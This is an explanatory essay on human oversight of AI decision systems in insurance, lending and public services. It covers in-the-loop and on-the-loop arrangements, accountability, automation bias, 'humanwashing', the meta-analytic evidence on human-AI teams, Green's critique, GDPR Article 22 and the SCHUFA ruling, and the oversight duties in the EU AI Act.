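# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI: how it supports accountability and when it gives a false impression of control

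## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must act before an automated system's decision takes effect. Organisations use the phrase when describing AI systems that help decide who gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first or how much to pay on an insurance claim. They usually mean to reassure people that somebody checks what the software proposes.

Human oversight is a wider term than "human in the loop". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

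Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person supplies feedback from which a model learns. This mix of meanings causes trouble because, as Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, the same term covers both a worker who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, overturn a hiring recommendation.

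In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. A remotely controlled robot has a real loop, in which sensors send information to a controller and instructions go back to the motors. A decision about a claim or a job application has no such return path. Baum and Laux keep the term but, instead of picturing a loop, ask what happens if the person does nothing. This causal question is easier to apply to an actual workflow.

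### Three arrangements

A person is in the loop if nothing happens until they act. Baum and Laux compare this position to a gate. For example, a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change stays in its lane until the driver confirms.

A person is on the loop, rather than in it, when the system proceeds unless they stop it. In a warehouse, for example, robots find and carry goods without waiting for the operator, who watches a dashboard and camera feeds and steps in when something looks wrong. The two arrangements can look almost identical on a screen. One window may require the reviewer's approval, while another gives the reviewer thirty seconds to cancel before the system proceeds. If the reviewer is away, only the first keeps the system from proceeding.

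In the third arrangement, the person does much of their work before the system runs. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself) that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It deals with dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting replies, booking meetings and turning down minor requests. If the head approved each one, there would be little point in having the agent. So the head sets limits in advance on what the agent may do, what it must keep confidential and when it must hand a matter back. Afterwards the head reads the records and revises the limits. Baum and Laux class this as a form of human on the loop, since the agent acts by default.

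One person can hold all three positions at once. A driver who confirms lane changes may also be able to override the car's choice of route. The same driver can't react in time to control emergency braking and can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

The timing of human review matters as much as its position. "Reviewed daily" could mean that someone reads a log of the previous day's decisions, in which case they can change how the system treats future cases but cannot stop what it has already done. It could also mean that the organisation holds each day's decisions until someone has read them, so the reviewer can still correct any of them.

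According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in-the-loop control is the strongest arrangement but also the slowest, and under high volume it turns into rubber-stamping, or approval without judgement. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking is in the loop by definition but oversees nothing, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better.

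A person's position in the loop also does not specify what they do. Output review means checking recommendations, decisions or actions one at a time. System supervision means watching and controlling the whole system's behaviour over time, with power to change, restrict or stop it. A spot-check is output review of a small share of cases, often after the outputs have taken effect.

### An insurer with 5,000 recommendations a week

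Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes a hypothetical insurer whose workflow used to produce 1,000 decisions or recommendations a week. With AI it produces 5,000, and the review team does not grow to match.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the AI recommends whether to pay each insurance claim and how much, and 2% of its recommendations are wrong. The company has three reviewers, each with 30 hours a week for review, so together they have 90 hours to find 100 wrong recommendations. If the same three people did the reviewing before the AI arrived, each recommendation now gets a fifth of the time it used to get.

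The company does not know which hundred recommendations are wrong, and until it measures, it does not know how many are. The share of errors that reviewers catch, their detection rate, could be 90% or 10%. In either case, the company can accurately say that "a human reviews every claim" as long as each recommendation passes a reviewer's screen.

### The people involved

Several people and organisations have a stake in whether those reviewers catch anything:

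- The provider builds the AI system or supplies it, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. Here a software company might be the provider, and the insurer is the deployer.
- The reviewer checks the recommendations.
- The system owner is the employee in charge of the system as a whole, who can have it changed or switched off.
- The affected person is whoever the decision lands on, in this case the claimant.
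- The examiner is an official of a supervisory authority who inspects how a regulated firm operates.
- The insurer, in its other sense, is the company that sells the deployer cover against liability for its mistakes. The claims company in the example is itself an insurer, so "liability insurer" is the safer name for the one that covers it.

An organization remains responsible for its decisions even when it uses an AI system bought from a provider. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), for states to issue to insurers. Under the bulletin, an insurer's decisions must meet the same legal standards whatever tools it uses, and its controls must cover third-party systems. Examiners may ask how the insurer developed or acquired a system, how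 it uses the system, and what the results were.

Oversight is often divided further within the organisation that deploys the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe an operator who monitors individual outputs, a domain expert who handles borderline cases, developers who track the system's behaviour over time and a compliance officer who monitors communication between the operators and the developers. They want the organisation to assign each task explicitly. Otherwise, when a claimant asks who made a decision, each person can say that someone else was responsible.

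### Accountability and its parts

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The definition comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) applies it to EU officials and agencies, who may answer to a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. Bovens calls each of these a forum, and argues that an organisation that faces no possibility of consequences is merely providing information. Transparency alone is not enough either. An insurer can publish a description of its AI system without giving any particular person the standing to question it.

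Software is poorly suited to being held accountable. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) observes that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, have a discussion with it or sanction it. So for now, a person or an organisation has to answer for what the AI does.

Suppose an insurer refuses a claim for a burst pipe that the policy plainly covers. Accountability for that refusal has four parts, and the insurer can easily provide some without the others.

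Somebody has to explain the refusal. A reviewer who saw a recommendation and a button, and little else, will not get far.

Somebody also needs the power to change the outcome. The reviewer may be able to reverse this refusal, but only the system owner can stop the system from making the same mistake with the next fifty burst pipes. Bovens's definition does not require the person who answers to have had such power, so an organisation can put someone forward to answer for something they could never have changed. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of human control, which arises when people have responsibility for preventing harm but not the agency to do so. "Responsible person" should mean a named individual who must explain a decision or a system and has the power to change it.

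The consequences that follow can be formal, such as a fine or disciplinary action, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they may fall on the company, the system owner or the reviewer. Baum, Kiener and their co-authors insist that owing an explanation is different from deserving blame. On their account, someone who set sensible limits for an AI agent and checked its work still owes an explanation when the agent causes harm, even if that person did nothing wrong.

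The last part is redress: the claimant gets the money, or at least a fresh decision. It is easy to forget, because a company could discipline the reviewer and pay a fine but still not pay for the pipe. Bovens's definition allows for redress but does not require it. Bovens notes that ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions, yet can be very effective at securing reparation. The definition in *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, explicitly includes correction and redress. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes appeal mechanisms that affected people can reach and use. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) shifts the emphasis from the reviewer to whether the person subject to a decision still has room to understand, question and reshape it, which a conscientious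 reviewer does not guarantee.

### How errors get past a reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. When a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats the decision as effectively automated.

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time as its inputs, model or use changes. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that tests before release cannot rule out drift because they mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out real-world conditions.

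Because of automation bias, three competent reviewers could work through the insurer's queue and still leave most of the hundred errors uncorrected. Drift could raise the number of errors to two hundred by the summer, and a reviewer who looks at one claim at a time might not notice.

### The false impression of control

A false impression of control is the gap between what an organisation says its oversight does and what it can show that the oversight does. This gap can exist even when the oversight works. If the three reviewers catch 95 of the 100 errors but nobody has measured this, the insurer still has a gap, which a good test would close.

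People often overestimate human control without anyone intending to deceive them. The EDPS warns that both deployers and affected people may assume that human operators will inevitably spot and deal with whatever goes wrong. Giving operators formal authority can encourage that assumption. The EDPS gives the example of Poland's public employment services, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, which on its own would have suggested that people were in control. But the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

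*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to disagree with the machine, instead of simply accepting the claim that a human is in the loop.

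Humanwashing is when an organisation presents nominal human review as a selling point. Wilson and colleagues model the word on greenwashing, which means making a product look better for the environment than it is. They use "humanwashing" for language that describes a system as favourably as possible and leaves out uncomfortable facts. An insurer would be humanwashing if it advertised "human-reviewed decisions" while knowing that its reviewers almost never changed anything. The motive can be legal as well as commercial, since some protections apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone.

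Humanwashing and overconfidence are hard to tell apart because outsiders can't see motives. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on the decisions and whether any work demonstrates it. Where the human has no evident effect, they presume humanwashing. That seems harsh on people who are merely overconfident, since they would fail the same test. But a claimant or an examiner can ask for the evidence without settling the motive.

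In a hypothetical example from Insurance Thought Leadership, an examiner asks an insurer, "How do you know this is working?" Answering that humans review 10% of the outputs would not settle the matter. For the company with 5,000 recommendations a week, neither would answering that humans review all of them. Whether human review gives that company control depends on its three reviewers, the system and the organisation around them. The company would also have to show evidence of that control before anyone else should believe it.

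## Deciding what the responsible person is for

The claims company has three reviewers but has not yet decided what they are there to do. They could catch wrong recommendations, explain refusals to claimants, or shut the system down when it goes wrong. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers, too, require a person in the process but rarely say what that person should accomplish, so nobody can judge whether adding the person worked. The paper distinguishes nine roles as illustrations and notes that one person often fills several at once.

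### Six purposes and what they demand

For example, a bank's model might recommend refusing a loan to a self-employed plumber because her income halved last year. The figure is correct, but the file leaves out that she spent five months recovering from an operation and has since returned to full-time work.

Most people think first of a reviewer who catches errors. This reviewer compares the recommendation with the evidence and must be able to change the result. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks: the power to make a relevant change, knowledge of what to do and when, control over their own conduct, and fitting intentions. A reviewer at the end of a double shift might fail the third condition, and one whose bonus depends on closing files might fail the fourth. But even a reviewer who meets all four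 will find no error in the plumber's file, because her income did halve and the model applied the bank's rule correctly.

She needs somebody who handles unusual cases, a role Crootof and colleagues call situational correction. Their example is a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust for it. The bank's equivalent of that physician would have to find out about the operation, through a conversation or another document, and would need permission to depart from the rule. The bank has a reason to limit that permission, because if everyone gets an exception, it loses the consistency that made an algorithm attractive.

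Correcting bias is a related job. A model can be accurate on its training data and still reproduce a pattern that society rejects. A reviewer who reads one file at a time will have trouble noticing the pattern, because it appears only across many files.

Giving reasons requires insight into how the system reached its result, but no power over that result. Without that insight, the person can only make up a plausible story afterwards. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. If a person delivers the refusal, the plumber might therefore find it more acceptable, even if the reasons she hears are wrong.

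Some people think it is disrespectful for a machine to decide something important about a person, however accurate the machine is. On the strong version of this view, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. On a weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, respect depends on what the human does, such as listening to the plumber's circumstances or giving her a chance to contest the refusal. A reviewer who silently approves every refusal might show her respect under the strong version, but not under the weaker one.

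Somebody also has to answer for the refusal. Crootof and colleagues accept that this might be the person in the loop, if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Sometimes nobody answers for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a ration shop in India that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, where no identifiable person was effectively responsible for denying someone food.

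The sixth purpose is to take over from the system or stop it when it fails. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that someone must have the power to suspend deployment. That person also needs figures on many loans, and the controls must make sense to the people using them. In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. Crootof and colleagues write that the captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither of two helmsmen saw it was the wrong station.

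In other roles, the person does less. They may be there to slow the system down, as when a regulator requires human approval of individual high-frequency trades, or to help the public use it. In two further roles, the person only has to be present, either to preserve a job or to signal that the organisation has done something about the risk. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently there to send that signal. They also point out that professionals who want to protect their jobs tend to say they are needed to catch errors. Separating these two motives is useful because, if the real concern is errors, improving the algorithm might work better than keeping a person in the loop.

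The plumber could meet several of these people and still not get the refusal overturned. An employee on the bank's helpline can tell her that her income was too low, but cannot change the result. Crootof and colleagues describe a motor vehicle office clerk in the same position, who can only answer complaints with "that's all the computer will let me do." The reviewer at the screen can overturn the refusal but never speaks to her, and the head of lending, who can switch off the model, will never see her file. The bank can truthfully say that it has people at three points in the process, yet nobody who hears about the operation can act on it.

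So the claims company should write down which purposes its three reviewers serve and who is responsible for the rest. It should also measure success at each purpose separately, because reviewers could have a high error detection rate while claimants still get inaccurate explanations.

### Whether people and AI do better together

If the reviewers are there to catch errors, the company is assuming that they and the AI together will do better than the AI would alone. Crootof and colleagues warn against taking this for granted, a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap" after an old way of dividing work into what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers who fall into it add a person to supply whatever the algorithm lacks, and overlook the new problems that arise when the two work together. Gaube and colleagues rank forms of oversight by how much they demand, from handover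 through error detection to synergy. Synergy requires oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention adds as well as those that come from the AI.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested for synergy by pooling 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. The effect sizes are expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

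Combinations of people and AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Anyone who cared only about the score would on average have done better to use the stronger one alone.

The losses came in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as a person checking a claim recommendation does. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19) that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

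Relative skill made a larger difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both outcomes. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves over the AI.

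The claims company could easily end up on the wrong side of this. Suppose its reviewers catch 60 of the week's 100 wrong recommendations, but also overturn 2% of the 4,900 right ones. They remove 60 errors and add 98. The week ends with 138 wrong decisions, when the AI alone would have made 100. To break even, the reviewers could overturn only about one in 80 of the correct recommendations. (If a wrongful refusal does more harm than an overpayment, the company would have to weigh the errors as well as count them.)

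Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and hardly any of these studies were in the earlier analysis. The pattern is the same with these newer systems, as people working with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

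In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better on both comparisons when each handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 collection had split a task this way in advance, too few to show much. The claims company could therefore consider letting its reviewers decide some kinds of claim themselves, instead of having them second-guess every recommendation. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in 2024, but in 2026 they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. They also found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, so results from crowdworkers may not carry over to trained claims staff.

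The pooled results also can't show what happens to reviewers after a year in the job. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) reports experimental work in which people relied more over time on assistance that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that people need practice to keep the skill of overseeing a system, and the AI now does the work that used to provide that practice.

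The relevant comparison depends on what the organisation could do instead. If law or policy rules out letting the AI decide alone, it is a real achievement for reviewers working with the AI to outperform people working without it. If the organisation could lawfully automate the decision, it has to ask whether its reviewers improve on the AI alone. Neither comparison measures whether anybody gives the claimant reasons, treats them with respect or answers for the decision.

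### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) bases an argument about policy on doubts about reviewers. Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, such as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

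The argument starts with a survey of 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion over the decision. Seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green then argues that none of the three approaches reliably protects anyone. An agency can escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a token reviewer, and the rule doesn't apply to many of the most controversial systems because a person already makes the final decision. Discretion fails because people sometimes trust a system too much and sometimes override it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges frequently override recommendations to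 release defendants before trial, and so detain more people.

The documents suggest that "meaningful" involvement means the reviewer can override the system, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. Green replies that most high-stakes settings already allow overrides, that explanations can lead people to trust a recommendation even when it is wrong, and that automation bias survives both training and explicit instructions to verify. These problems reflect an old irony of automation, in which organisations adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to check it. The 2024 meta-analysis found its largest losses in that situation.

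An ineffective safeguard is itself harmful because it makes a flawed system look safe to adopt. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if the score must not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise but, when criticised, called it a mere second opinion that a person would review. Such arrangements also move blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

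Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which puts the main check before adoption, when an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

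The agency would also need evidence that people can oversee this particular algorithm. Green suggests running laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will use the algorithm, and monitoring its use after launch. Finally, the agency would publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology. City departments must report on the technology they want to use, and the City Council discusses the report in public before voting.

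### Replies to Green

A poor human check may still be better than none. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to flag people for benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it sent them questionnaires, charged them with fraud if they didn't respond, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these automated findings wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

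The Michigan figures are good evidence against having no check, although nearly half the accusations were false even with a reviewer. They also can't show how much of the improvement came from the reviewers. Suppose both groups of cases started out alike, with 93 false accusations and 7 true ones in every 100. To end up with 44% false while keeping all the true ones, the reviewers would have had to reject about 87 of the 93 false accusations. That is a detection rate of about 94%, which is hard to reconcile with the studies that Green cites. More likely, the cases that reached a reviewer were different to begin with.

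Green also opposes simply removing the reviewer. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly argues that oversight remains a necessary safeguard, though current versions rest on problematic assumptions about human judgement. Institutional oversight would still need a reviewer. Even if an elected council approved a claims system that is right 98% of the time, somebody would still have to find the 100 wrong recommendations it makes each week.

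A more constructive reply is to expect reviewers to fail sometimes and design their role accordingly. This approach, known as institutionalised distrust, borrows from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections, divide powers and put twelve people on a jury because any one person may be incompetent or self-interested. An organisation can likewise demand evidence of its overseers' competence, replace auditors before they grow too close to the firms they audit, have several people decide together, and let affected people appeal. These measures have drawbacks. Rotation removes auditors just as they get to know a system, and a group can amplify its members' mistakes as easily as cancel them.

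Legislators share at least some of this distrust. The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier examine the legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Green calls it an open empirical question how much review can improve through better design, and names some promising measures, such as having reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

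Green is right that an organisation citing its reviewers as the reason its AI is safe should be able to show that they make it safer. Many policies still don't require this. Spatola found in 2026 that human review was becoming the default safeguard in American rules for public-sector AI. Green is also right that a good reviewer can't make a system acceptable if nobody should be using it. Facial recognition, for example, would expand surveillance even if it never made a mistake.

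The claim that people can't do the job is too general. The evidence varies widely between tasks, and the 2024 meta-analysis found gains where people alone outperformed the AI. Green himself cites an evaluation of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His narrow definition also excludes system supervision, so his evidence doesn't apply to a manager who monitors a system's error figures and can suspend it.

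His case against overrides also doesn't settle whether people should be involved for other reasons. The plumber deserves an explanation and a hearing even if the bank's model predicts defaults better than its staff do. It matters more to her that the person who hears her out can do something about the refusal.

Green wrote about governments, and a private insurer has no elected council to approve its software, but it can still use his first stage. The claims company could test its three reviewers on old claims whose right answers it already knows before it relies on them to check new ones.

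## What the law accepts as human oversight

The insurer could measure its reviewers' detection rate by testing them on old claims, but none of the main laws on human oversight sets a minimum rate. They regulate what the reviewer does or could do. The weakest rules require only that a person be present. Stricter rules require that the person be able to intervene, and the strictest require that their judgement influence the result.

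The laws also attach different consequences to involving a person. Under EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy rules, the restrictions on automated decisions don't apply when there is enough human involvement. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, and providing it exempts nobody from the other rules. For some health insurance denials, California and Arizona require a clinician to make or individually review the decision.

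### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Refusing a claim for a flooded house would probably count too, while paying a small claim in full probably wouldn't.

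The article is worded as a right, but according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice has read it as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

There are three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as medical records.

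A literal reading of "solely" in Article 22 would let a company avoid the article by adding the kind of token reviewer that Green describes. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that this qualification has long been a concern.

Europe's data protection authorities rejected the literal reading in joint guidelines in 2018, though these don't bind the courts. Under them, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

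### SCHUFA and the score that was already a decision

The Court of Justice first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her only a general outline and treated the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

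The Court disagreed. According to Michalsons, it ruled that calculating a score is itself automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The Court relied on the referring German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The Court also worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. Under that reading, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant this information, and the bank could not supply it because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling places the Article 22 obligations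 on the credit agency as well as the lender.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because staff followed the scores in almost all cases. That is a fair reading, but the Court did not specify how often people must depart from the scores before they are no longer drawing strongly on them.

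A rule based only on how often people follow the machine would also give odd results. Even three perfect reviewers at the claims company would accept 4,900 of its 5,000 weekly recommendations, and so would follow the AI "in almost all cases". To show that the reviewers had influenced those 4,900 decisions, the company would need evidence of how they reached their conclusions, such as the documents they opened or the reasons they recorded.

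If a software supplier sells fraud scores to several insurers that refuse nearly every claim with a high score, the supplier may itself be making automated decisions about people it has never dealt with.

### The five abilities in the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include those for the uses listed in its Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists some of these uses, including recruitment, creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The system that recommends whether to pay a claim for a burst pipe is therefore probably not high-risk, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to its refusals. The bank's model that recommended refusing the self-employed plumber a loan is a better example.

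The bank can't avoid the high-risk rules by using human reviewers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's current consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Paragraph 4 lists five things a system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

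Ability (a) is to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance. The bank's reviewer should know that the model uses last year's income and has no information about illness. They should also be able to notice if refusals suddenly double.

Ability (b) is to remain aware of automation bias. The Act specifically mentions systems that give people recommendations, such as the bank's. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this provision because it requires only awareness, which is difficult to enforce, and puts the duty mainly on providers. A reviewer may over-rely on the AI because of the screen's design or workplace pressure, and being aware of the bias does not remove either cause.

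Ability (c) is to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "0.7", the reviewer must be able to find out whether that is the applicant's chance of repaying, her chance of defaulting or the model's confidence in its own answer.

Ability (d) is to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The plumber needs somebody to have this power. An override replaces the recommendation before it takes effect, while a reversal undoes a result afterwards, so a reviewer who can only override cannot change the decision once the refusal letter has gone out.

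Ability (e) is to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, through a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For a robot arm, that state may be standing still. The bank has to work out what a safe state is for its own system. If the software refuses every application it can't process, switching off the model would harm the applicants the button is meant to protect. Holding their applications for a person to review would be safer.

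Article 14 doesn't require anyone to use these five abilities, and it doesn't generally require a human in the loop. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a human on the loop may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

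### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which can include oversight measures for the bank to carry out. Otherwise, it may organise its staff as it likes.

The word "support" in Article 26 could matter more than it seems to. A reviewer with the competence, training and authority the article also requires still can't oversee much with 400 files to clear in a morning. Time is arguably a form of support, though the article doesn't mention it.

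The bank must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. It must report any serious incident immediately. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

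Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months. At 5,000 recommendations a week, that would cover about 130,000 recommendations. But if the reviewer clicks "approve" in separate case-handling software, the AI system's logs may contain every recommendation and no record of how long anyone looked at it. Deployers must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

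IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends documenting who the named reviewer is, what they have authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, where they escalate problems, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This advice is sensible but goes beyond what Article 26 explicitly requires.

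### New dates, and guidance that is still missing

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The regulation attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready in time. It did not change the wording of either article.

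If a system such as the bank's model is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Omnibus also softened the separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

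The European Commission has yet to explain what effective oversight looks like in practice. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that even the classification guidelines were not final. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own *Human oversight guideline* (2025) and plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus.

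A European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is further along but still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body DIN's edition of the draft, which was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. The contents that DIN lists include overseers' reaction time, overload, retrospective review and situations in which a person cannot intervene in real time. They also include a clause on testing for automation bias, which would improve on the Act's requirement that overseers be aware of it. A deployer can use the draft for planning but can't rely on it as proof of compliance.

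Under Article 50 of the AI Act, organisations must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. For this exemption, the European Commission (2026) describes human review as the deliberate examination of the content's substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" do not qualify, and the exemption lapses if AI substantively alters the text after sign-off.

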